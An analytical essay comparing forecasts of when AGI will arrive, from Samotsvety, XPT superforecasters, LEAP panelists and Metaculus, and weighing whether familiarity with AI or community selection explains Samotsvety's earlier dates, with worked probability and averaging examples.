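| 2100 | 73% | – | 74.8% |

Samotsvety's probability for 2042 is more than twice the superforecasters' on either question. For later dates, the comparison depends on which answer better represents what the superforecasters believed. By 2070, the gap is 39 percentage points on the closing survey but only about 10 on the Bostrom question, and by 2100 there is no gap on the Bostrom question. The claim that the groups barely disagree is therefore defensible for the end of the century, but not for the next two decades.

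Each question has advantages. The closing survey matches Samotsvety's definition and had many more respondents. The Bostrom forecasts were made in the tournament, where forecasters worked in teams and were rewarded for accuracy. Samotsvety's forecast resembles the closing survey because it came from a survey of members, but it also resembles the tournament because those members had previously discussed AI risk together.

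Timing cannot explain the gap in the closing survey. The superforecasters answered that survey after Samotsvety made its forecast, and some must have answered after ChatGPT came out. If ChatGPT made people expect AGI sooner, asking both groups on the same day would have produced a larger gap.

### How much the superforecasters' answers depended on the question

The superforecasters' forecasts for 2070 vary widely with the milestone. They gave a 3.8% chance of a year of economic growth above 15%, the survey's definition of transformative AI, and a 13% chance of AGI. Their answers about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists imply about 42%, and their median of 2060 for "advanced AI" implies more than 50%.

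Hadshar also derived a less direct estimate from "biological anchors", a model by the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model uses comparisons with biological systems such as the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. It then projects when someone could afford that much. The XPT superforecasters had forecast some of the model's inputs, including the price of computing hardware and how much developers would spend on it. With those forecasts, the model gives roughly a 35% chance that the necessary computation will be attainable by 2070, about nine times the superforecasters' direct forecast for transformative AI.

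A forecaster can give very different forecasts for these milestones without being inconsistent. A superforecaster might reject Cotra's assumptions about how much computation is needed, or think that an AI could pass all four "advanced AI" tests and still be unable to do most jobs. Explosive economic growth also requires companies and governments to use AI, which could take decades. The answers suggest that superforecasters thought the "advanced AI" tests were much easier to reach than AGI, so their 2060 median for the tests makes their AGI timelines look shorter than they were.

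It is harder to explain why the forecast was 13% for AGI but 42% for Bostrom agreeing that AGI exists, since he would presumably need some evidence before agreeing. But the two figures come from different sets of people. Only 26 to 31 of the 78 superforecasters in the closing survey had answered the Bostrom question. If those who chose to answer it took AGI most seriously, their median would be higher than the whole group's, and the difference could arise without any forecaster contradicting themselves.

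The format in which people answer can also affect their forecasts. In research that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they gave a "1 in X" chance instead, after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Few people have good intuitions about such small probabilities, so the format probably affects AGI forecasts less. But the superforecasters' 1% for 2030 is small enough that its exact value deserves little weight.

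### Samotsvety's change of definition

Samotsvety's 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and the superforecasters' 1% are often compared, though they use different definitions and were made at different times. Samotsvety defined AGI by a Turing test, while the superforecasters' question depended on Bostrom's opinion. The XPT forecasts closed 30 days before ChatGPT's release, and Samotsvety's came 52 days after it. Samotsvety's September forecast allows a fairer comparison because it preceded both ChatGPT and the end of the XPT. It has no figure for 2030, but its 32% by late 2042 was well above anything the superforecasters' answers imply for that year.

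The same problem affects comparisons between Samotsvety's own forecasts. Interpolating between its January figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 51% chance of AGI by late 2042, up from 32% in its forecast four months earlier. Samotsvety described its earlier forecasts as "a bit lower", but did not give the new definition as a reason for the change.

The new definition probably accounts for some of the increase. An AI could pass a long conversation with judges before it could replace a plumber or was cheap enough to replace anyone, although reading the definition "in spirit" would reduce the difference. Nobody asked the members the September question again in January, so there is no way to tell how much of the 19-point rise came from the new definition and how much from members changing their minds. Citing the whole rise as evidence of ChatGPT's effect on well-informed forecasters would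 be a mistake.

### Whether the averaging method matters

Samotsvety used the geometric mean of odds to combine its September forecasts, while the XPT figures are medians. Samotsvety's eight January forecasts for AGI by 2030, which can be used to compare the two methods, were 39%, 28%, 26%, 35%, 40%, 33%, 20% and 23%.

The eight answers have a mean of 244/8 = 30.5%. Their median, halfway between the fourth and fifth values of 28% and 33%, is also 30.5%. The geometric mean of odds requires first converting each probability *p* to *p*/(1 − *p*), so 39% becomes 0.64 and 20% becomes 0.25. The geometric mean of the eight odds is 0.43, which converts back to 0.43/1.43, or 30.0%. Discarding the highest and lowest answers first, as Samotsvety did in September, gives 30.4%.

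The averaging method makes slightly more difference to the date, which is 2038 using the median and 2041 using the mean. Averaging the members' probabilities for each year instead gives a 50% chance by around 2042, by interpolation. All three dates are still about 18 to 22 years before the XPT's 2060, so the choice of method explains little of the gap.

The methods agree here because the members' forecasts were close together. The superforecasters' answers to the closing survey were more spread out. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, but about 20 of the 78 gave at least 50%. The median would be the same however far above 13% those 20 answers were.

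Hadshar's summary does not include the individual answers, but an invented example shows roughly what a different averaging method might do. If 20 superforecasters had said 70%, 19 had said 25% and 39 had said 5%, the median would be 15%, close to the real one. The geometric mean of odds would be 18% and the simple mean 27%. In this example, switching to Samotsvety's method would add about three percentage points, and even the simple mean would be about half of Samotsvety's 52%.

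### Reading LEAP's forecasts

From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed LEAP's panelists on how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and on when this would happen if it did. The Institute's post defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

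A footnote to the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote has no cost limit and does not require success in every occupation. According to the post, the full survey report has the details of the questions. Until their wording is checked, a difference of a few years between LEAP's dates and another group's means little.

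People may still disagree about whether AGI exists after it has arrived, so asking about the panel's opinion gives the Institute something it can check. But LEAP is due to run only until 2028, so for most dates this century, panelists have to imagine a vote that may never take place.

Forecasts of this kind are easy to misread, as an earlier LEAP question shows. In its first survey, in mid-2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the Institute had corrected the wording by early December 2025. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread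 the question in the same way.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. She should answer with the expected share, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, even though she gives rapid progress only a 23% chance. The correction affected one of the survey's 18 questions, and one of the researchers argued that it had no large effect on the overall findings.

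The 2026 question about AGI largely avoids this problem because it asked for the probability that a majority would agree. The panelist in the example expects a majority to choose the rapid scenario only if rapid progress happens, so she would give that majority a 23% chance, the same probability she gives rapid progress.

LEAP's published median years need a separate adjustment, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption:

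- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

A 50% chance lies halfway between the last two values, or at about 2057 by linear interpolation. This date is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other.

The superforecasters on the panel also gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives by then. This implies a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median is later. The post gives no upper quartile for them, but if their uncertainty was spread like the experts', their unconditional median would be around 2054.

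Samotsvety's 2041 allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives and LEAP's 2047 does not, so the two should not be compared directly. On LEAP's basis, Samotsvety's January 2023 forecasts give a date of around 2036. Its members gave AGI an average chance of 81% by 2100, and 2036 is roughly when their averaged forecasts reach half of that, about 40%. The LEAP superforecasters' date is 11 years later, although they were forecasting more than three years afterward and had seen the AI systems released in between.

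## The case that knowledge of AI explains the shorter timelines

Most of the gap remains after accounting for differences in wording, timing and averaging. In late 2022, under nearly the same definition of AGI, Samotsvety gave it a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the superforecasters' closing survey implies about 6%. The familiarity explanation is that the forecasts differ because Samotsvety's members had paid attention to AI and most superforecasters had not.

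### What its advocates claim

In a review of AGI forecasts for 80,000 Hours, co-founder Benjamin Todd gives several reasons for discounting the XPT superforecasters. They lacked expertise in AI, they made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and some of their predictions about the computing power used to train AI had already proved wrong. They had also qualified as superforecasters by predicting near-term events, a skill that may not carry over to a new technology decades away. Todd makes this last objection to Samotsvety and Metaculus too, so it does not favor the AI-focused groups.

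Todd writes that Samotsvety had engaged "much more deeply with AI", but warns that its members were selected for their interest in the subject. He gives some weight to every group he reviews, but trusts the superforecasters less because they lack knowledge of AI.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, found that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about cause and effect.

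McCluskey partly blamed the format. The tournament had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to focus on at least 15, which left little time for the disagreements about AI that mattered most. But he also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, even among the experts. If he was right, the XPT did not compare informed forecasters with uninformed ones. Another participant complained that the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning. These impressions are weak evidence, because people can easily mistake disagreement for ignorance.

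Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, goes further than Todd and argues that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind. He has talked about AI with a few superforecasters and found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable about it. The main arguments he heard relied on general patterns, such as how rarely new technologies cause extinction. He suggests that anyone inclined to defer to them on AI should meet one and check whether their arguments have a technical basis.

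A critic replied that Larsen's case was partly circular, since he was using his own views about AI to dismiss people who rejected those views. Larsen agreed that he was relying on his own views but denied that this was circular. He thought that good reasons to defer to someone include correct arguments and a strong track record on the subject, and that none of them applied to superforecasters' views on AI. Judging people by their arguments is sensible for Larsen, but it is little help to someone who has not yet decided whose arguments are correct.

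### Lifland's ranking

When Lifland published Samotsvety's first forecasts in September 2022, he ranked sources by how much weight he would give them. He was ranking forecasts of existential risk from AI, but most of his reasons apply to timelines as well. From most weight to least, his order was:

1. Individuals with great judgment who have spent a great deal of time forecasting AI risk, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith
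2. Samotsvety's combined forecasts
3. Superforecasters' combined forecasts
4. AI experts with great judgment who have not spent much time forecasting AI risk
5. Everything else, including Metaculus and surveys of AI researchers

Lifland was least sure about ranking AI experts fourth, and could imagine moving them up to second. He thought most AI experts had incoherent views about very powerful AI because they did not consider it their job to forecast its effects. He valued good judgment combined with time spent thinking about advanced AI. Larsen's version of the familiarity explanation puts more emphasis on technical knowledge.

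Surveys of AI researchers do contain the incoherence that Lifland describes. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than people. They gave only a 20% chance that AI would be able to automate all occupations by 2079, although occupations are made up of tasks. But the XPT superforecasters contradicted themselves too, in their answers about economic growth.

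The researchers' answers are also a test of whether knowing about machine learning leads to early dates, and the result depends on the question. In the 2022 survey, their median for "every task" was about 2060, 13 years later than in the 2023 survey. Interpolating between Samotsvety's September 2022 forecasts gives about 45% by 2060, close to the researchers' 50%. On the question about occupations, the researchers were much closer to the superforecasters, who gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070. Samotsvety and the superforecasters both forecast cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, which resembles both of the researchers' questions.

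### The argument from matched skill

The familiarity explanation is more than a complaint about superforecasters. Its advocates can argue as follows:

1. Samotsvety's members and superforecasters are about equally good at forecasting.
2. Samotsvety's members have paid more attention to AI.
3. The groups do not differ in any other way that affects their AGI forecasts.
4. Therefore, attention to AI explains why Samotsvety's dates are earlier.

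Many advocates also conclude that the earlier dates are more likely to be right, which requires the further assumption that following AI closely improves forecasts of AGI rather than just changing them.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Half of Samotsvety's listed members are Good Judgment superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) put the group's performance at about the 98th percentile and judged that the group could probably repeat it. The Good Judgment Project used a similar cutoff, naming the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters, although the two pools of competitors were different.

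Lifland thinks the first premise understates Samotsvety's skill. He was "pretty confident" that the group was better than superforecasters, though he admitted his bias. As one example, he cited a forecast from a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84% and he put it at 55%. Their Brier scores would be 0.84² = 0.71 and 0.55² = 0.30. Another forecaster pointed out that anyone choosing examples afterward can find mistakes by even an elite group, and that a fair test would use questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and said he would welcome such a contest. If Samotsvety's members are better forecasters, their skill could also explain their earlier dates, and the argument from matched skill no longer isolates the effect of attention to AI.

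The third premise is the hardest to defend. Samotsvety's members also had closer ties to effective altruism and had discussed AI risk together. In addition, no one was randomly assigned to follow AI. A forecaster who already expects AGI soon has more reason to read about it, so short timelines could lead people to follow AI as well as result from following it.

### How knowledge could change a forecast

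Someone who knows little about a technology can start from a base rate, using a rule such as Laplace's law. In late 2022, 66 years had passed since the field of AI got its name, and no one had built AGI. By that law, the chance of AGI in the next 20 years was 20/(66 + 20 + 1), or 23%.

Laplace's law gives nearly four times the 6% that the superforecasters' closing survey implies, so they did not simply apply it. But the law assumes that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the field's first year, which is hard to believe. "Semi-informative priors", another method that some Samotsvety members used, lets a forecaster choose a lower starting chance. If that chance is 1 in *m*, the chance of AGI in the next *k* years, after *n* years without it, is *k*/(*n* + *k* + *m* − 1). Setting *m* to 2 gives Laplace's law, while setting it to 300 gives a 20-year chance of 20/(66 + 20 + 299), or 5%.

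| AGI by | Starting chance of 1 in 300 | XPT closing survey | Laplace's law | Samotsvety, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2042 | 5% | about 6% | 23% | 32% |
| 2070 | 12% | 13% | 42% | about 52% |

The superforecasters may not have used such a formula, and 1 in 300 is only an example. But a superforecaster could have reached 6% by starting from a skeptical base rate, without any false belief about the AI systems of 2022. Replacing that base rate with Laplace's law raises the 20-year forecast by 18 percentage points, twice the difference between the Laplace forecast and Samotsvety's.

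Larsen makes a similar point about AI risk. He thinks base rates are still useful even when there are direct arguments, but that the important step is choosing the right base rate, and he sees AI as more like a new species than an ordinary technology. Knowing how AI works might help with that choice, but two well-informed people could still disagree about which historical cases are relevant.

A forecaster who follows the field closely can also project its progress year by year. She might begin with how quickly developers are increasing the computing power they use to train AI, and how quickly better algorithms are reducing the amount they need. If computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective computing power grows 12-fold each year, or about 250,000-fold over five years. She would then look at which abilities appeared after earlier increases,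 guess which would come next, and consider what might interrupt the trend, such as a shortage of money or a war over Taiwan. Finally, she would estimate the chance of AGI arriving in each year.

Under Laplace's law, each year without AGI lowers the chance of AGI in the next year, from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2030. In a year-by-year projection, the chance can rise as AI improves. If it is 1% in 2023 and rises by one percentage point a year to 8% in 2030, the chance of no AGI in those eight years is 0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.92, or 69%. That leaves a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, the same as Samotsvety's forecast in January 2023, compared with about 11% under Laplace's law. I chose these yearly chances only to illustrate the method, since Samotsvety did not publish its members' own.

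The weakest step in such a projection is inferring abilities from computing power. Nobody knows how much computing power would be enough for AGI, so two forecasters could agree about every trend and still give dates decades apart. McCluskey could also easily see why a generalist would distrust the trends. Someone who relied on news headlines would have seen 75 years of hype, with AI always predicted to be about 30 years away. He thought the industry had recently gone from overstating its progress to understating it, but conceded that such a quick reversal would be unusual.

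### Why Samotsvety revised its forecast

In its January 2023 update, Samotsvety attributed its move to earlier AGI dates partly to thinking more in terms of individual years and partly to spending time with current AI systems. Members had also thought more about the subject, including whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments, and had noted that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

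This is better evidence for the familiarity explanation than a comparison between groups, because nearly the same people answered both times. But the group did not estimate how much each reason mattered, and some of the change probably came from its new definition of AGI.

Some of the new information was also available to everyone. Superforecasters could read about Microsoft's talks in the news, and anyone could try ChatGPT. If contact with AI systems moved Samotsvety toward earlier dates, similar contact should have moved generalists in the same direction.

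New technical evidence about AI does not always make people expect AGI sooner. In the discussion of Samotsvety's September 2022 forecasts, Misha Yagudin wrote that a survey of language technology researchers had surprised him and moved him somewhat toward later dates. Its results conflicted with a premise of Daniel Kokotajlo's argument for short timelines, that a trillionfold increase in computing power would be enough. Yagudin added that new findings about scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to its size and training, could shift his forecast by 10%.

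### How much knowledge separated the groups

Samotsvety had only a modest advantage in technical expertise, and the group's main shared reading was Carlsmith's report on AI risk. An advocate can argue that even a little knowledge makes a large difference when the other group has almost none. Someone who has used current systems and read one serious report may be much less likely to dismiss recent progress as hype.

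However, Carlsmith's report is an argument about risk as well as a source of information. Lifland expected "tons of skepticism" when Samotsvety discussed it, but almost every member gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. The group did not publish what members believed before reading the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed their minds or they already agreed with much of it.

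### Whether superforecasters needed to be specialists

Superforecasters became famous for doing well on subjects they had no special training in. The best-known claim is that they beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, but the evidence for it is poor. The figure came from a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, and much of the underlying data is still classified. It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting within their own specialties.

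The XPT offers a better comparison. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Generalists can therefore sometimes make up for their lack of specialist knowledge, perhaps by reading specialists' work. But the questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the overall result could hide a difference on AI alone.

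Defenders of the familiarity explanation argue that AI is a special case because most people pick up a passable understanding of politics from the news but, before ChatGPT, learned little about machine learning that way. Political events also have closer precedents than developments in AI do. Chess is at the opposite extreme from politics, since nobody would expect a geopolitical forecaster to find better moves than a grandmaster. AGI probably falls between the two, because its arrival depends on investment, regulation and international conflict as well as on technology.

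The superforecasters also had chances to learn about AI. During the XPT they could read surveys of AI researchers, and specialists had incentives to share their best arguments with them. Yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. According to McCluskey, participants had to divide their attention among dozens of questions, which may help explain this result.

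In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study that avoided this problem by focusing on AI risk. It included 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. Even so, the skeptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

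Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive this century. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

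The organisers chose participants because they disagreed about risk, so the skeptics were not typical superforecasters. The study also contains little information about whether the skeptics expected powerful AI in the 2030s or the 2080s. But they had spent weeks on the subject and understood the opposing arguments, so a lack of close study cannot explain their disagreement.

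## The case that community selection explains the shorter timelines

If weeks of study do not make forecasts converge, the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters may depend more on the communities they came from than on what they knew. According to the selection explanation, people in and around effective altruism already expected AGI fairly soon, and the AI-focused groups drew their members and arguments from that community. Their shorter timelines would then mostly reflect what the community already believed.

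This explanation is compatible with everyone being honest and good at forecasting. Samotsvety's members could be excellent at predicting wars and elections and still have picked up their views on AGI from the people around them. This would not have lowered their scores, because most of the questions they had answered resolved within a year.

Selection could have affected who received an invitation, who chose to answer, which arguments members heard and whose opinions they deferred to.

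### Who joins and who answers

Samotsvety's founders recruited some people through social connections. They also looked for sensible comments, and judging those is partly subjective. A founder who took advanced AI seriously might find the comments of a forecaster who dismissed it less thoughtful, and pass her over even if she was equally accurate. Nothing published shows that this happened, and most invitations went to users of Good Judgment Open, where the questions are mainly about subjects other than AI.

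Members also chose whether to take part in each forecast. In January 2023, Samotsvety warned that members who found AI important or interesting might have been more likely to join the discussion. Nearly the same people had forecast in September, so that forecast could have had the same bias. Alex Lyzhov, the doctoral student in machine learning, forecast in September but is not among the ten people thanked in the January post, so the members who knew most about AI did not always take part.

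Any Metaculus user can answer the site's AGI questions, but someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's AGI forecasts come from people unusually interested in AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that forecasting platforms may overrepresent technologists with a particular outlook. A change in who answers could even move the Metaculus median without anyone changing their mind.

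Some skeptics refuse to answer surveys on principle. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts when AI would be able to do most human jobs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, replied, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email to answer, to find out whether such refusals had distorted the results.

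Only three of the 28 non-respondents answered. Two gave dates earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third gave one earlier than the mean but later than the median. These answers don't suggest that non-respondents expected AGI later, but the other 25 still did not answer, and they probably included the firmest skeptics.

### Which arguments members hear

Nuño Sempere, one of Samotsvety's founders, made the best-known case for this mechanism in January 2023, the month the group updated its forecasts. He was explaining why very high estimates of existential risk from AI made him uneasy, but much of his reasoning also applies to timelines. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments that AGI is important and dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding counterarguments.

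Sempere quoted a discussion in which a Samotsvety member compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so a fair-minded person who looks into the debate will find that the defenders have an answer to everything. Likewise, someone who thinks the case for AI risk is nonsense will do something else rather than spend years writing rebuttals. The member noted that this imbalance does not show that the side with more defenders is wrong, since defenders of evolution have also compiled answers to every creationist objection.

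A numerical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are equally many good arguments on each side, and each should double or halve the odds of AGI within 20 years. Someone who hears all of them ends up where she started. But suppose she starts at 6%, the figure implied by the superforecasters' closing survey, and hears three more arguments for early AGI than against it. Her odds rise eightfold and her forecast becomes 34%, slightly above Samotsvety's 32%, even though she has weighed every argument correctly. Real arguments overlap more, so three would usually move a careful forecaster less.

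Sempere also suspected social pressure. He noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and AI safety organisations are based, tended to become more worried about AI. He thought leaders there treated agreement with the case for short timelines and high risk as a sign of rationality. But people in the Bay Area also meet more AI researchers, so the increase in worry after moving could also support the familiarity explanation.

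Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, had earlier reached a similar view of the literature. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he thought that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and effort they attracted, and that very few skeptical experts had fully engaged with them.

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, disputed Sempere's account. He thought people had put plenty of effort into arguing against AI risk, though much of it was shallow. He argued that after decades of debate, any arguments not yet made were unlikely to be decisive. He also pointed out that machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on AI risk and have a strong incentive to argue that their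 field is safe. MIRI had started out trying to build AGI quickly and came to fear it only after its founder examined his own assumptions.

These replies are more convincing about risk than about timelines. A researcher who wants her field to look safe has no particular reason to predict that AGI is far off, and one who is raising money may prefer to predict that it is close. Still, MIRI's history shows that a community can reach an unwelcome conclusion by thinking about a subject, so a one-sided literature does not by itself establish that its writers began with their conclusion.

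Samotsvety's members had discussed this problem before making their January forecasts, which were still higher than September's. They may have decided that the bias was small or corrected for it too little. Sempere took part in both sets of forecasts. In his essay, he gave about a 40% chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and wrote that he did not consider AGI soon particularly likely. Samotsvety's September forecasts imply about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070. The milestones differ, but he seems to have been more cautious than the group, though his estimate was still well above the superforecasters' 13%.

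### Deference to the same few authors

Few people have time to build their own model of when AGI will arrive, so many use someone else's estimate. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* advises them to name their source instead of just giving a median such as 2040. Otherwise, if two people say 2040 because both have read Ajeya Cotra, a listener may count her opinion twice.

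In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums for effective altruism and AI risk answered a survey launched in the same post. They listed the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. They most often named Cotra and their own judgment, each at least twice as often as any of the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Because Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had all been associated with Open Philanthropy and relied on similar assumptions, the organisers also counted them as a single cluster.

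The survey probably understates deference. People like to think they have worked things out for themselves, and the forms did not define how much thought makes a view independent. One person who read the results admitted that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates strongly influenced even the views they considered independent. However, anyone could respond to the survey, and the results do not show how much Samotsvety's members or Metaculus's users deferred to others.

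Evidence about Samotsvety is more limited. Eli Lifland ranked Cotra's and Carlsmith's individual forecasts above his own group's combined forecast, and most members had read Carlsmith's report. The dates were also close together. According to Hadshar, Cotra's 2022 median for transformative AI was 2040, the same year as Metaculus's median for general AI that October. Samotsvety's mean median three months later was 2041. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent estimates, because people on each side had read the others. Samotsvety's members clearly did not defer completely, though, since their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060.

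The superforecasters read these authors too. One XPT team's summary listed the views of Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus community among the stronger arguments for an early date, and suggested deferring to them somewhat unless there were strong arguments against doing so. It also listed Karnofsky's forecasts, which gave about a 50% chance by 2060. The superforecasters still gave much later dates overall, so reading Cotra and Karnofsky was not enough to persuade them. Samotsvety may have trusted Cotra and Karnofsky more, or found their arguments more convincing.

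### How strong the selection would have to be

Suppose 20% of all strong forecasters give AGI a 40% chance by some date, and the other 80% give it a 10% chance. Their average is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. For selection alone to raise the average to 32% in a group drawn from them, the share *s* of its members with short timelines must satisfy 40*s* + 10(1 − *s*) = 32, which gives *s* ≈ 73%.

Among all strong forecasters, the ratio of those with short timelines to those with long ones is 20 to 80, or 0.25. In the group it is 73 to 27, or about 2.75. Forecasters with short timelines must therefore be 2.75/0.25 = 11 times as likely to join. In a group of eleven, 73% is about eight members. A random draw of eleven strong forecasters would include eight or more with short timelines less than once in 4,000 tries, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

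Elevenfold selection can result from weaker selection at several stages, because the effects multiply. If forecasters with short timelines are 2.2 times as likely as others to pass each of three stages (getting an invitation, accepting it and answering the survey), they are about 11 times as likely to end up in the forecast.

The last of these stages can have had only a limited effect, because few people could have stayed away. Samotsvety now lists 16 members, 11 of whom forecast in September 2022. Even if the other five were all members by then and all had long timelines, members with short timelines would have been only about 2.7 times as likely to respond (8 out of 8, compared with 3 out of 8). Forecasters with short timelines would still need to have been about four times as likely to join Samotsvety.

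The required ratio also depends on the assumptions. Samotsvety combined its members' forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which in this example gives more weight to low forecasts than a simple average does and raises the ratio from 11 to about 17. Assumptions closer to the real data lower the ratio. In the XPT's closing survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070. If those forecasters averaged 70% and the rest averaged 10%, a group would need a ratio of about 7 to reach Samotsvety's 52%.

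Samotsvety's membership was selected roughly this strongly on one characteristic, ties to effective altruism. Six of its eleven forecasters had been highly engaged effective altruists before joining. Only about 9% of the XPT's superforecasters had even attended an effective altruism meetup, a much weaker connection. The odds of having the respective tie were about 12 times higher in Samotsvety (6 to 5) than among the XPT's superforecasters (9 to 91).

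Not all forecasters with ties to effective altruism have short timelines. Suppose that 9% of strong forecasters have such ties, and that 60% of those have short timelines. If 20% of all strong forecasters have short timelines, then about 16% of those without ties must have them. The average forecast of a group with six tied members out of eleven would then be 22%, which covers a little over a third of the gap between 16% and 32%. If every tied forecaster had short timelines, the group's average would be 28%. In this model, ties to the movement therefore cannot explain the whole gap. The five Samotsvety forecasters from outside the movement also gave 26%, compared with the 15% that the model would predict for them.

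Something else would have to explain the rest of the gap. The founders may have favored people with short timelines whether or not they were effective altruists, or members may have influenced each other after joining. The members may also have learned something about AI that the superforecasters had not.

### Why agreement among members adds little

Averaging cancels forecasters' independent errors, but not the errors they share. If all eight of Samotsvety's January forecasters had relied on the same mistaken argument, the group could not have corrected the error by adding eight more people who believed that argument.

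Suppose that each forecaster's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of *n* forecasts is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Independent forecasters would achieve the same variance with only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

people, which is the effective number of independent forecasts. Eight forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8. The table applies the formula to Samotsvety's January forecast, the XPT's closing survey and Metaculus's general AI question in mid-2026.

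| Correlation between errors | Samotsvety, 8 people | XPT closing survey, 78 people | Metaculus, about 1,900 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 78 | 1,900 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

As a group grows, its effective number of independent forecasters approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.5, a crowd of any size is no more informative than two independent forecasters. Nobody can measure ρ for AGI forecasts until the outcome is known, so 0.5 is only an example. Even if ρ were 0.1, Metaculus's 1,900 forecasters would be equivalent to about ten independent ones.

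The spread of a group's forecasts does not measure any error its members share. Samotsvety's eight forecasts for AGI by 2030 had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. If the members' errors were independent, the standard error of the average would be 7/√8, or about 2.5 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be three times as large, and the forecasts would be closer together than the members' true uncertainty warranted.

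The formula applies equally to the superforecasters. Those in the XPT had worked in teams and read the same summaries, and most had become known through similar tournaments. If their errors were as correlated as Samotsvety's, their 78 answers would provide barely more information than Samotsvety's eight. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to trust both groups' averages less, but they don't indicate which group is wrong.

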